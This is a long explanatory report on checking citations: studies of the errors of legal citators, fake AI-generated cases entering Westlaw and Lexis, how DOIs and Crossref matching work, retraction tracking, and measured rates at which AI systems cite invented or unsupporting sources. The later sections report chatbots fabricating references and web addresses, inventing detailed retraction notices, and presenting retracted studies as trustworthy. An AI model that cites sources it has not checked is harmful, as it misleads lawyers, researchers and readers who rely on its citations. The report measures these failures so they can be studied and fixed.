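Kirschenfeld started with 116 cases that had yellow flags in KeyCite. For 31 of them, KeyCite and Shepard's listed the same later decision as the harshest treatment of the case, but in 17 of these their labels for that treatment differed materially. After reading the opinions, Kirschenfeld judged Shepard's label accurate in 11 of the 17 and KeyCite's in nine. The sample is too small to rank the two services, and it contains only cases where their labels differed, so the error rates would be lower across all 31.

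In 2018, Paul Hellyer, a law librarian at William & Mary Law School, published a much larger test. He took 73 decisions published by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit in January 1984 and looked them up in Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite. He found 357 later citations of these decisions that at least one service had marked as negative, then read the later opinions and compared them with the labels. Shepard's and KeyCite had each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative citations, and BCite more than two thirds.

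The services also disagreed. All three marked the treatment as negative in only 53 of the 357 citations (15 percent), and they agreed on the kind of negative treatment in only 40. Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026) quotes Hellyer's conclusion that the result a lawyer gets depends mainly on which citator the lawyer uses.

The sample includes only citations that at least one service had flagged, 357 in all, so the results don't show that a citator is wrong about one case in three. The sample leaves out later decisions that cited the 73 cases without criticism and that every service correctly left unmarked. A case may also have several negative citations, and seeing any one of them is enough to warn a lawyer.

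But the sample also leaves out any negative treatment that all three services missed, so the true error rate for negative citations is probably higher. Suppose a service got 100 out of 300 negative citations wrong, and all three services missed another 30. Its error rate would be 130 out of 330, or 39 percent instead of 33. Nobody knows how many all three missed, because Hellyer would have had to read every later decision that cited the 73 cases, flagged or not, to find out. The figures also come from one court and one month, and describe the services as they were in 2018.

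Another objection is that Hellyer's judgement is only one person's. Hellyer replied that at least two citators disagreed on almost 90 percent of the negative labels, so they could not all be right. If these conflicts are only differences of opinion, the services are selling opinions, but none of them labelled any citation as ambiguous.

How much the errors matter depends on their type. Niedringhaus, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that the omissions tended to involve unpublished opinions, which may be less of a problem for lawyers. The labelling errors were more serious. Four cases in the sample had later been overruled by the Supreme Court. Every service mislabelled at least one of them, and one service mislabelled three. Some of these mistakes led the services to mislabel other decisions that referred to the overruling.

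In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) reused Hellyer's annotations to test language models, and their data show more clearly what the sample contained. They set aside the ambiguous citations, which left 329, and found the full text of the later opinion for 239. "Distinguished by" was an acceptable label for 132 of the 239, so more than half involved one of the mildest kinds of negative treatment. The labels for overruled, reversed and otherwise invalidated cases appeared only 30 times. Only ten citations were neutral but wrongly marked as negative by a service, so false alarms explain little of the disagreement between the services.

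A wrong label usually does less harm than a missing one, because it still leads a careful lawyer to the later decision. Kirschenfeld objects that if a warning means only "read the case", lawyers are paying a great deal to be told to do what they should be doing anyway. This seems too harsh, since a lawyer who has read the old case still needs to know which of perhaps hundreds of later ones to read. Kirschenfeld is more convincing in arguing that no citator can certify a case as good law, because a case without a flag may have had no negative treatment, or the service may have missed it.

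Readers who trust an incomplete record may do worse than those who have none. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested this with language models judging whether a cited document was still in force. With a correct record of which documents had been replaced, the models did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers removed some replacements from the record, the models caught markedly fewer of those outdated citations than they had from the texts alone. Labelling the record as unverified or incomplete brought three of the four models most of the way back to their text-only performance, but their false alarms returned too. Lawyers may behave differently, but the result suggests that a citator should show what it covers as well as what it has found.

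Independent tests of the commercial services are rare. In 2013, Susan Nevelow Mart compared the later cases that KeyCite and Shepard's listed for particular points of law in 90 decisions, and found an overlap of only 33 percent. She measured which cases a researcher would find and didn't test whether the labels were right. No independent test on the scale of Hellyer's 2018 study seems to have followed it. In Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026), which covered the new AI citators, Filevine's product manager still cited Hellyer's study as evidence against the old ones.

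The vendors also publish comparisons, but these are marketing. In LexisNexis' *Study Confirms Shepard's Delivers More Citation Research Analysis Than KeyCite*, company researchers looked up 1,000 insurance and construction cases. Shepard's had some analysis for 96.2 percent and KeyCite for 17.9 percent. This counts signals without testing whether they are correct, and it favours Shepard's, which also marks positive and neutral treatment. KeyCite leaves most cases blank because it flags only negative treatment, so a blank is often correct. The two services gave the most serious warning, that a case is no longer good law, at similar rates (3.5 percent for KeyCite and 3.2 percent for Shepard's), but the comparison does not show whether they flagged the same cases.

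Free Law Project is building a public benchmark that could allow better tests. Gao's *Citator Expert Annotation Project* (2025) reports that at least two legal experts read each case and a third decides where they disagree. Close to 4,000 citations in Supreme Court opinions had final labels by September 2025. Citations on which the experts cannot agree go in an "Ambiguous" category, which Hellyer found the commercial services lacked.

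### A fake case in the database

Lawyers also use citators and case databases to check that a case exists, but in June 2023 both of the main American services briefly contained a fake case. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers had filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT invented. Judge Castel's order punishing them discussed the fake decisions by name and attached a copy of one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it.

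In UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a librarian reports that Westlaw and Lexis then took in both the order and the full text of the attached fake case, and added live links to the fake citations inside it. The services presumably treated the attachment like any other court document and turned whatever looked like a citation into a link. Within a few days, both had added disclaimers and replaced the text with an image, so readers could view the case but not search it or follow its links.

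Both services now have a routine for such decisions. Westlaw puts an editor's note at the top warning of "unverified citations, likely generated by AI tools" and explaining that links are unavailable. In June 2026 Lexis was introducing a notice with a pink triangle, and planned to add an explanation of what is wrong with each suspected fake. The problem might be an invented case, an invented name attached to a real citation, or a false quotation or holding attributed to a real case.

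An invented case name attached to a real citation is especially hard for software to handle. The volume and page numbers that a model makes up often belong to another case, and both services have at times linked the fake name to that case. Lexis intends its new system to prevent this by not linking suspected fakes to anything.

By 5 June 2026, Lexis had put its warning on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797. The two services differ in what they contain and what their editors notice, and their counts of the courts that have cited *Mata* also differ, with 289 in Shepard's and 265 in KeyCite. The warnings also depend on a court having recognised the fake and written about it. If a judge unknowingly relied on an invented case, nothing would prompt the editors to add a warning. Only one other court has cited *Varghese*, in a 2026 decision about the dangers of invented cases.

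### Who can look up a case

The three big citators require subscriptions, so most people cannot use them from home. Some law libraries offer them to visitors, and Jenkins Law Library's *Case Verification* guide lists all three as available on its computers. For everyone else, the best American option is probably CourtListener. Its lookup tool takes a citation such as 494 F.2d 885 and returns the decision, if the database has it. The reader can then check that the case name matches and read the text. The AI checker that Liu and colleagues built tries this lookup first, then a search by case name, and turns to the open web only if both fail.

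CourtListener is large but incomplete. When Demir and Canbaz searched it in August 2025 for the later opinions in Hellyer's 329 unambiguous citations, they found 239, or 73 percent. Some of the others were missing from the collection, and some had only a Lexis number, which a free database cannot easily match to a case, so a failed lookup does not prove that a case is fake. The gaps are shrinking. In 2024 CourtListener added historical decisions digitised by Harvard's law library, and according to Price (2026), in *Free Law Project is Scanning America's Case Law*, Free Law Project planned to scan another 2.5 million pages by the autumn of 2026.

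Free copies of a decision often lack the page numbers of the printed law report, which makes page references hard to check. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, give this as the reason their best checker caught only 18.2 percent of wrong page references, although it caught every invented case. Courts can solve the problem for new decisions by issuing them with their own official citations. Access to Law's *Open and Timely Access to Final, Official, Citable U.S. Caselaw* (2024) reports that appellate courts in a growing number of American jurisdictions have done this over three decades, and that many of them thereby ended their dependence on one commercial publisher.

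Canada has gone further in opening its case law to human readers. CanLII, a free non-profit database, covers every Canadian jurisdiction and most court opinions, so Liu and colleagues argue that Canadian courts can reasonably expect even people without lawyers to confirm that a case exists. But when they wrote, CanLII did not allow automated agents, so a free tool could not run that check for a user. CourtListener, by contrast, allows automated access, and in August 2026 Google Cloud (2026) announced a connection that lets its AI system for law firms query the database directly.

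Finding a case is easier than finding out whether it is still good law. Free Law Project promised in *Our 2025 Director's Letter* (2025) to launch a free AI citator in 2026. In its first tests, which used models that are now well out of date, only one model found more than 90 percent of the overruled Supreme Court decisions while also scoring above 80 percent on F1, a measure that penalises false alarms as well as misses. Overruled Supreme Court decisions are among the clearest cases for a citator, since the Court usually says when it is overruling one. Without such a tool or a subscription, a reader has to check a decision by finding and reading the later ones, much as Greenleaf did.

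## What did DOIs and Crossref make checkable, and what did they leave out?

A volume and page number can identify a court decision for centuries because the pages of a printed book stay in the same order. On the web, a publisher that redesigns its site or sells a journal may change thousands of addresses at once, breaking references that use the old ones. A Digital Object Identifier, or DOI, avoids this by giving a document a permanent name that does not depend on its location. The system dates from 1998, according to *Information and documentation — Digital object identifier system* (2025), the ISO standard that defines it.

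### How a DOI works

Crossref, which registers DOIs for most scholarly publishers, gives the example of 10.7774/cevr.2016.5.1.19, the DOI of a 2016 article about a possible *Helicobacter pylori* vaccine. The prefix, before the slash, is the number 10, which begins every DOI, followed by a number belonging to the organisation that registered the DOI. The publisher chooses the suffix, after the slash, and may use each one only once. This suffix contains the journal's initials, the year, the volume, the issue and the first page, but other suffixes are arbitrary, and the DOI Foundation's *Numbering* (2017) warns users to infer nothing from the characters. Even the prefix does not show who is responsible for a work now, because the DOI stays the same when a journal changes hands.

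To register a DOI, the publisher sends Crossref a record with the work's title, authors, date and other details, plus the address of a web page about it. Crossref runs some checks, such as whether the publisher has permission to add articles to that journal. It then stores the record and enters the DOI and the address in a shared registry. When a reader clicks a DOI link, a server called a resolver looks up the address and sends the browser there. If the page moves, the publisher changes one entry in the registry, and every copy of the link still works.

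This depends on publishers keeping their entries up to date, which Crossref's membership terms (Crossref, 2025) require. Each DOI must lead to a working page that describes the work or links to it, and publishers must promptly correct any errors Crossref reports. They must also make their best efforts to have an outside archive keep copies. If a publisher permanently stops hosting a work, Crossref can point the DOI to the archive.

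The DOI lets readers do the first two of the eight tests quickly. Anyone can look it up for free, see whether it belongs to a real work, and compare the registered title and authors with the reference. It helps less with the third test, because it may lead to a page that only offers the article for sale. It also doesn't fix the version. The DOI Foundation lets registration agencies decide whether a changed document needs a new DOI, so a reader who follows the link may find a different text from the one the author cited.

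A DOI could also point to the exact passage cited, since the rules allow one for a single paragraph or even a quotation. But most of Crossref's records are for journal articles and books, so a DOI usually leads to a whole work and the reader still has to find the passage.

### Why publishers founded Crossref

In the late 1990s, publishers wanted the references in their online articles to link to articles on other publishers' sites. Hendricks, Tkaczyk and colleagues explain in *Crossref* that the publishers needed a neutral organisation to exchange the links, because otherwise each publisher would have had to negotiate with every competitor. A hundred publishers would have needed 4,950 separate agreements. The publishers founded Crossref in 2000 as a non-profit association, and by 2026 it had about 25,000 members in 167 countries.

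Each member must add DOIs to the references in its own publications in return for receiving links from everyone else. Crossref's *Reference linking* advises new members to start within 18 months of joining, and under the 2025 terms the duty lasts as long as they remain members.

Crossref's aim was to help readers move between articles, and checking citations was a by-product. A publisher that looks up every reference may notice one that doesn't exist, but Crossref's membership terms don't require it to investigate failed lookups. *A pipeline for matching bibliographic references with incomplete metadata* (Guenci, Heibi and colleagues, 2025) also reports that more than 698 million references, out of over 1.8 billion, reach Crossref without a DOI.

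### Matching a reference to a DOI

When a publisher submits a reference without a DOI, Crossref's software tries to find one. According to Crossref (2026), about half of the citation links in its database come from this matching and the rest from publishers.

Crossref's older method splits a reference into parts, such as author, journal, volume and page, and looks for a record with the same details. This works badly when the reference has an unusual format or a part is missing. Crossref's *Matchmaker, matchmaker, make me a match* describes an alternative, which is to give the whole reference to a search engine that ranks records by similarity. The software can accept the top result if its score is high enough, or first compare the details of the best candidates with the reference, a step called validation.

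Before ChatGPT's release, Crossref tested these methods on 2,000 real references that publishers had submitted as plain text without a DOI. A researcher established the right answer for each, largely by hand. In the results below, precision is the share of a method's links that were correct, and recall is the share of all the correct links that the method found.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
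| Older method | 98.95% | 86.85% |
| Search, with a fixed minimum score | 86.86% | 81.91% |
| Search, with the score adjusted for the reference's length | 77.12% | 91.21% |
| Search with validation | 98.09% | 94.56% |

Search with validation made slightly more wrong links than the older method but missed fewer than half as many correct links. For example, it matched a 2014 article on supercomputing even though Crossref's record listed no authors. Search without validation did poorly, and in one version almost a quarter of the links were wrong. A search engine will usually return the most similar record it has, even when the right one is missing.

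### Why a match is not proof

The detailed results for search with validation show how little a match, or the lack of one, proves by itself.

| Outcome | References |
|---|---|
| Matched to the right record | 1,129 |
| Unmatched, and there was no record to find | 791 |
| Unmatched, although there was a record | 58 |
| Matched to the wrong record | 7 |
| Matched, although there was no record to find | 15 |

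The software left 849 of the 2,000 references (42 percent) unmatched. Given the date of the test, few if any of them can have been invented by a language model. In 58 cases the software missed a record that existed, often because the record or the reference was incomplete or contained errors. The other 791 had no record to find. Many real works have no DOI, and some have a DOI from another agency. The DOI Foundation runs a lookup service that shows which agency is responsible for a given DOI.

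Someone who treated every unmatched reference as fake would therefore have made hundreds of false accusations. The share would be lower in an ordinary reference list, because Crossref tested only references that had arrived without a DOI. Still, people who build tools for publishers know the problem. The documentation for one such tool, Inera's *Crossref Reference Checking & Correction*, explains that the tool reports how many references matched rather than how many failed, because many may fail.

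Matches are more reliable, but 22 of the 1,151 were wrong. Sometimes the software picked a related work, such as a book instead of one of its chapters. The errors that matter most for AI citations are matches for references that had no record, because a fabricated reference has no record either. The test included 806 such references, and the software linked 15 of them (1.9 percent) anyway. The rate could well be higher for fabricated references, because models tend to build them from pieces of real ones, and a similarity-based search may match these more readily than a reference to an obscure report.

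Matching software also has to tolerate errors in references. Crossref's *The myth of perfect metadata matching* points out that a perfect method would have to tell harmless discrepancies from those that signal a wrong match, which would take nearly complete knowledge of the context. It is sensible to ignore a wrong volume number when linking a reference if everything else fits, but a reader checking the reference needs to see that error. A checker built on matching should therefore display the record it found next to the reference and mark the differences, instead of only reporting a match.

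### The articles that collected other articles' citations

Kriváchy (2025) showed in *Incorrect Citation Association for Articles in Online-Only Springer Nature Journals* that wrong citation links can pile up for years. Online-only journals often number their articles instead of using page numbers. In most formats, Springer Nature's public data service left out the article number and gave every article's starting page as 1. Software that relied on this data probably recorded many citations as pointing to page 1 of the volume, and databases then credited them to Article 1.

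Kriváchy compared the citation counts of these first articles with those of other articles published in the same journal at about the same time. In *Nature Communications*, for example, he compared Article 1 of the 2025 volume with 322 articles from the same day. The first articles nearly always had far more citations. In both *Nature Communications* and *Scientific Reports*, five of the ten most cited articles were the first in their volume. He thinks the problem probably began around 2011, when the data service opened.

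Crossref found about 150,000 wrong links to Springer Nature articles. *Improving our reference matching strategy to reduce incorrect citation links* attributes a quarter of them to data from publishers and three quarters to Crossref's own matching, which still used the older method. Crossref changed the method on 29 January 2026 to prevent new errors of this type, but in March it had not yet corrected the old links.

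These links make up fewer than one in 10,000 of the nearly 2 billion citation relationships in the database, so testing a random sample of references would probably have missed them. They did serious damage because they all pointed to the same few articles.

The episode also shows an advantage Crossref has over legal citators. An outsider found the fault using free public data, and others could repeat his analysis. Testing Shepard's or KeyCite requires a subscription and weeks of reading. In August, Crossref (2026) announced a plan to make its links easier to audit as part of a $4.9 million rebuild of its systems. Under the plan, it will label the matches it adds so that users can tell them from links supplied by publishers.

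### Did DOIs make citations more accurate?

Baethge and Jergas's review found no trend in support error rates while DOIs spread through scholarly publishing in the 2000s and 2010s. We would expect this if DOIs help readers confirm that a source exists and identify it, but not check whether it supports a claim. Crossref's data record that one article cites another, but not the sentence that makes the claim or the passage it relies on.

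The flat trend is only weak evidence about what DOIs did, because nobody compared similar citations with and without them. Over the same years, online databases also made it easier to find a paper, read only its abstract and cite it. That could have increased support errors while easier access to sources reduced them. The studies also sampled different journals and used different methods, and their results are compatible with a modest fall in errors.

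A better test would compare journals that began linking their references at different times. Raters could check citations from before and after each journal started linking, and compare the change with the change in journals that had not yet started. Counting bibliographic errors would also be useful, because DOIs should have reduced them. The median rates for those errors come from studies published by 2007, so we can infer little from them about the period since.

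Crossref (2026) says that a DOI confirms only that someone has published the item and is "not a mark of quality or endorsement". Crossref accepts almost any organisation that produces scholarly or professional material, and it does not assess what they publish.

Crossref wants more power to act against dishonest members. In August 2026 it opened a consultation on new Member Practices, which it planned to publish in December. The draft would forbid members from selling authorship or references, and from registering references that do not appear in the article. Such references would give the cited works credit that no reader could trace. Members would also have to respond promptly to concerns about their data. Crossref could suspend or expel a member for a pattern of deception, but it would still not intervene in individual cases, so a reader who finds a citation that misrepresents its source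 would have to take it up with the journal.

### How readers learn about retractions

Since 2006, Crossref has also run a service that lists the later works citing an article. Crossref's *Cited-by* explains that the list covers only works registered with Crossref, so its counts differ from those of other services. The list is also incomplete because close to half of all Crossref records contain no references or too little detail to link them. Like other scientific citation indexes, the service does not label how each later work treats the article it cites.

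Readers can check whether a publisher has registered a correction or retraction by clicking Crossmark, a button that publishers place on articles. In the walking example, a reader could learn of the 2018 correction this way only if the journal had registered it. The draft Member Practices would require publishers to keep a page online for every retracted article, mark the article's record, and register the retraction notice as a separate record linked to it.

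The other main source is a database started by Retraction Watch, a news site about retractions, and now distributed free by Crossref. According to *Predicting retracted research*, the database's staff look beyond publishers to sources such as journal databases, institutional reports, social media and tips, but still miss "stealth" retractions, which publishers never announce.

Together these services do part of a citator's job. A retracted article is like an overruled decision, and a corrected article is like one overruled in part. But there is no standard warning, like the yellow triangle lawyers would expect, for an article that later studies failed to confirm or whose conclusions other researchers have limited to certain patients.

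Authors often miss even the clearest warnings. Thornhill (2026), in *Retracted, but still cited*, combined the Retraction Watch data with an open index of citations and found 979,533 citations of 46,425 retracted papers. Of those with a usable date, 33.4 percent came after the retraction. Some of the citing authors may have been discussing the retraction, and others may have finished their papers before it happened, but half of the late citations came more than 614 days after the notice. Thornhill cautions that the count depends on several choices of method that most studies do not state.

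### Do AI systems notice retractions?

A language model without web access is unlikely to identify a paper as retracted. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models, without web access, the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers. He chose papers that had received a lot of attention online and whose retractions were old enough to appear in the models' training data. Each model identified only 12 to 18 percent of them, and all three missed the same 125.

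The models' explanations were often that nothing in the text mentioned a retraction, as if the question were about the abstract. When a title began with "RETRACTED:", as three did by accident in a comparison set, the answers were nearly always right. The models wrongly flagged only about one in a thousand papers in good standing as retracted, but some of these false alarms included made-up, detailed retraction notices. A system would probably do much better if it looked up each paper's status and gave the model the result.

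Chatbots in normal use also did badly at identifying retracted papers in 2025. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 50 retracted papers by the anaesthetist Joachim Boldt, 50 of his unretracted papers, and 32 papers by other researchers named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18 percent of Boldt's unretracted papers but only about 4.5 percent of the other researchers' papers, which suggests that they were judging papers partly by his reputation.

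Most users would never ask about a retraction, so it matters more whether a system mentions one unprompted. Thelwall and colleagues submitted 217 retracted or otherwise questionable articles to ChatGPT 30 times each and asked it to evaluate them. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the problems. *AI misuse of retracted literature* asked three chatbots one question about each of 93 retracted papers on stem cells. ChatGPT based its answer on retracted work 74 times, Grok 3 53 times, and DeepSeek once. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying which paper a question was about, so DeepSeek's low count may not mean it was better at avoiding retracted work.

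For *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on the ten most cited retracted papers and five recently retracted ones. For each paper, they asked for an overview of its topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and then asked whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight of the 15 papers. The three tools designed for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did not answer all five correctly for any paper.

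The research tools may have done worse than general chatbots because they relied on databases that their makers seldom updated. The test was small. It was strict in counting "heavily criticized" as a wrong answer for a retracted paper, but lenient in giving a tool credit for leaving a retracted paper out of an overview, even if the tool had failed to find the paper.

Some research tools can already flag a retracted study, so the failure is avoidable. Tay asked several of them about a well-known retracted study of mentorship in science (*How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*). Some, including Elicit and Ai2 ScholarQA, flagged the retraction, while others, including Scite's assistant and Undermind, summarised the study without a warning. One paper is too few to rank the tools.

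Chatbots can still recommend retracted papers without saying they were retracted, though they have improved a great deal since 2025. In October 2026, McIntosh and Agrawal reported in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* that they had asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on how soy labels affect taste. It recommended a study by the food researcher Brian Wansink as the most relevant and did not mention that the journal had retracted it in 2017.

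*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes making such failures count in the benchmarks that developers use to compare AI research systems. Its score is

R = 1 − U / max(1, C),

where C is the number of citations a system uses to support claims, and U is the number of retracted works it cites as support without a warning. The maximum prevents division by zero when a system cites nothing. A system that supports its claims with 40 citations, two of them to retracted papers without a warning, would score 0.95. Retracted papers are rare, so most systems would score close to 1 on ordinary questions, and the score becomes informative mainly in fields with many retractions. Software can find the retracted papers by looking up their DOIs in the Crossref and Retraction Watch data. To calculate U, someone must also read the answer and decide whether it warned the reader.

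## How often do AI systems cite sources that do not exist or do not support them?

Published error rates for AI citations run from about 1 percent to 95 percent. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers counted. Some checked only whether the cited work exists, some checked whether it supports the claim, and others counted wrong answers instead of wrong citations. The rates also depend on how old the system is and whether it wrote its references from memory or searched first. The newest models tested, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, appear in a May 2026 paper, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

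### References from memory

The simplest test is to ask a model for references and look them up. In a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, cited by Rao and colleagues, 55 percent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 percent of GPT-4's did not exist.

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025. They asked each model for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science, and extracted about 332,000 references. Their software searched for each title in bibliographic databases and then on the web. A reference passed if its title was more than 90 percent the same as one the software found, so a long title could differ by a word or two. The software ignored wrong authors and years. When the researchers checked 800 results by hand, all 400 passes and 392 of the 400 failures were correct.

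Half of the references failed overall, with failure rates of 14 percent for DeepSeek's model, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, 51 percent for GPT-5 and 95 percent for Tencent's Hunyuan. A model's general reputation was evidently a poor indicator of how reliable its references were.

The subject and the date also made a large difference. On average, the models invented 29 percent of references about computational linguistics but 80 percent of those about digital libraries. Of the references dated 2000, 28 percent failed, compared with almost 99 percent of those dated 2025. We would expect recent references to fail more often, since a model's training data includes few papers from the months just before its training ended and none from afterwards. When the researchers repeated a request, real references reappeared more often than invented ones, and the most frequent were famous papers.

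The length of the list made no consistent difference to how often models invented references, although a model might be expected to invent more as it runs out of papers it can recall. Xu and colleagues call their rates a controlled baseline, not an estimate for everyday use, where people usually want references for a particular argument.

Turning on web search made no consistent difference either, although later tests found that search greatly reduces invented references. Some of these models may have written their references without searching, even though search was available.

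### Court documents and legal research tools

Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 prompts to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which was at some point the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The prompts asked for legal documents like those in which courts had found invented cases. The models produced more than 8,000 citations, which the researchers checked in CourtListener and Westlaw. A citation failed if the case did not exist or if its name did not match the volume and page.

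The share of bad citations fell from about 25 percent for GPT-3.5 to 1.23 percent for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). The newer models also put more citations in each document, and a single invented case can get a lawyer into trouble. If errors are independent, a document with ten citations has a 12 percent chance of containing at least one bad citation at GPT-4o's rate and a 49 percent chance at GPT-5.1's. With 20 citations, the chance at GPT-5.1's rate is 74 percent. Errors probably cluster in certain documents, which would make these chances somewhat lower.

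The cause of the rise is unclear. Obscurity may explain part of it, since newer models cite less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did, and models are less accurate about obscure works. But it cannot explain all of it, because the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases and had the lowest failure rates. The series ends in late 2025 and includes only the free default models, so it does not show whether the rise continued or whether OpenAI's stronger models did better.

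Retrieval has not stopped legal research tools from hallucinating, although companies that sell them said it would. In February 2024, an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations in one Westlaw tool "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) asked Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools and GPT-4 more than 200 legal questions and read the answers themselves. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained incorrect information or falsely asserted that a source supported a statement. By this definition, each of the three legal tools hallucinated in 17 to 33 percent of its answers. GPT-4 did so more often, and an earlier study of general models had found rates of 58 to 82 percent on legal questions.

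These rates are per answer, so they are not comparable with the per-citation rates that Liu and colleagues report. An answer with ten good citations and one false sentence counts as hallucinated. The definition also covers errors in answers that cite real cases. Lexis+ AI answered one question with the "undue burden" standard from *Casey*, an abortion case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Shepard's, from the same company, is supposed to prevent this kind of error.

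The hallucination rates also make tools that often fail to answer look more reliable than they are. Ask Practical Law AI, one of the Thomson Reuters tools, gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent of the questions, because it refused, didn't address the question or cited nothing. It hallucinated on at least 17 percent, so more than two fifths of its complete answers contained hallucinations. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42 percent of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 33 percent, so a similar share of its complete answers contained hallucinations. Lexis+ AI did better, answering 65 percent accurately. All of these results come from GPT-4-era products and are weak evidence about the same companies' current tools.

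### Invented web addresses

Search should prevent invented links, because a system that has found a page can copy its address. SourceCheckup, an influential 2025 medical test by Wu and colleagues, seemed to confirm this. According to Rao and colleagues, it found that only 40 to 70 percent of the web addresses from models without search were valid, and concluded that models with retrieval avoid inventing addresses.

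Rao and colleagues' own results are less reassuring. They collected about 23,000 web addresses from ten systems with web search. Eight were ordinary chatbots, and two were research agents, which search repeatedly and then write a long report with citations. The researchers counted an address as invented if it was dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine. The share of invented addresses ranged from 3.0 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3 percent for Google's research agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

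Web archives can help distinguish invented links from links to pages that have since disappeared. Four OpenAI models with search together produced about 110 dead links, and the Wayback Machine had no copy of any of them. If those links had come from an outdated search index, some of the pages would almost certainly have been archived. By contrast, about 65 percent of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent pointed to pages that had once existed, which suggests that the agent found those links by searching.

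The two research agents together invented 10.7 percent of their addresses, against 4.8 percent for the chatbots. The agents' combined rate mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied almost three quarters of their addresses. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5 percent, a lower rate than most of the chatbots, so the combined rate does not show that agents in general are worse.

The true rates could easily be lower than those Rao and colleagues published, which include real pages that nobody archived. When the researchers used a real browser to open 600 addresses with unclear errors, such as timeouts, 89 percent were live or merely blocked to software. It therefore seems doubtful that the published rates are a lower bound, as the researchers consider them to be.

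The newest agents seem to have almost stopped inventing web addresses. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents on questions from two public benchmarks. For every model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of the links worked. GPT-5.4 had one failure in 2,159 checks. Failures include paywalls and pages that had moved, so the rate of invention must be lower than the failure rate.

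### Real sources that do not support the claim

Citations to sources that don't support the claim are more common than citations to sources that don't exist, and they are harder to measure because someone has to read the source. In 2023, Nelson Liu, Zhang and Liang audited AI search engines and found that citations fully supported only 51.5 percent of the sentences. A later comparison, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, concluded that all eight AI search engines it covered were bad at citing news.

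In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured incorrect references separately from claims that the cited source did not support. They gave models difficult questions about law, medicine, research and programming, asked two follow-up questions for each, and told the models to cite sources for factual claims. Outside programming, they checked up to five claims from each answer. Another model, GPT-5 mini, judged whether the reference was correct and whether the source contained the claim, using software that could find a source and read its full text, including PDFs.

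One model cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of factual test questions, to support the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the reference was correct, but under the paper's criteria, answers must not change over time.

The results below are for the research questions, which Fan and colleagues wrote from the abstracts of scientific papers. The last column is calculated from the other two. It excludes claims with a bad reference and gives the share of the rest that their sources did not support.

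| Model | Bad reference | Bad reference or unsupported claim | Unsupported, where the reference was good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, from memory | 28.1% | 75.3% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2, with search | 6.4% | 52.6% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, from memory | 38.6% | 84.0% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.6% | 24% |

Search removed more than three quarters of the bad references from both models, but it reduced support errors much more for Claude than for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues noticed that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from a link. GPT-5.2 may therefore often have cited more authoritative sources without opening them.

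Between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later in the conversation, presumably because the model relied on its own earlier text.

The questions were deliberately hard, and half of the research questions came from papers with no more than 30 citations. On more than 120 claims, the judge agreed with two human annotators about the reference 97 percent of the time and about support 88 percent of the time. The two humans agreed with each other about support 92.5 percent of the time.

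Onweller and colleagues found a similar gap in longer reports. They also used a model to judge whether each linked page was about the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it. They first compared 50 to 100 of the model's verdicts with their own.

| Model | Link worked | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
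| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Almost all of GPT-5.4's citations would have looked fine to a reader who clicked on them and glanced at the pages, but about half failed a closer reading. Newer models were not always better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on Sonnet 4.5, from 52 to 59 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2.

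Two of the scoring rules probably make these results look worse than they are. A citation failed if the page contradicted the fact, if the judge could not find the fact there, or if the judge was uncertain. The researchers also assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered all the uncited sentences before it. People often read such citations that way, but a remark the citation was not meant to cover can then count as a support error.

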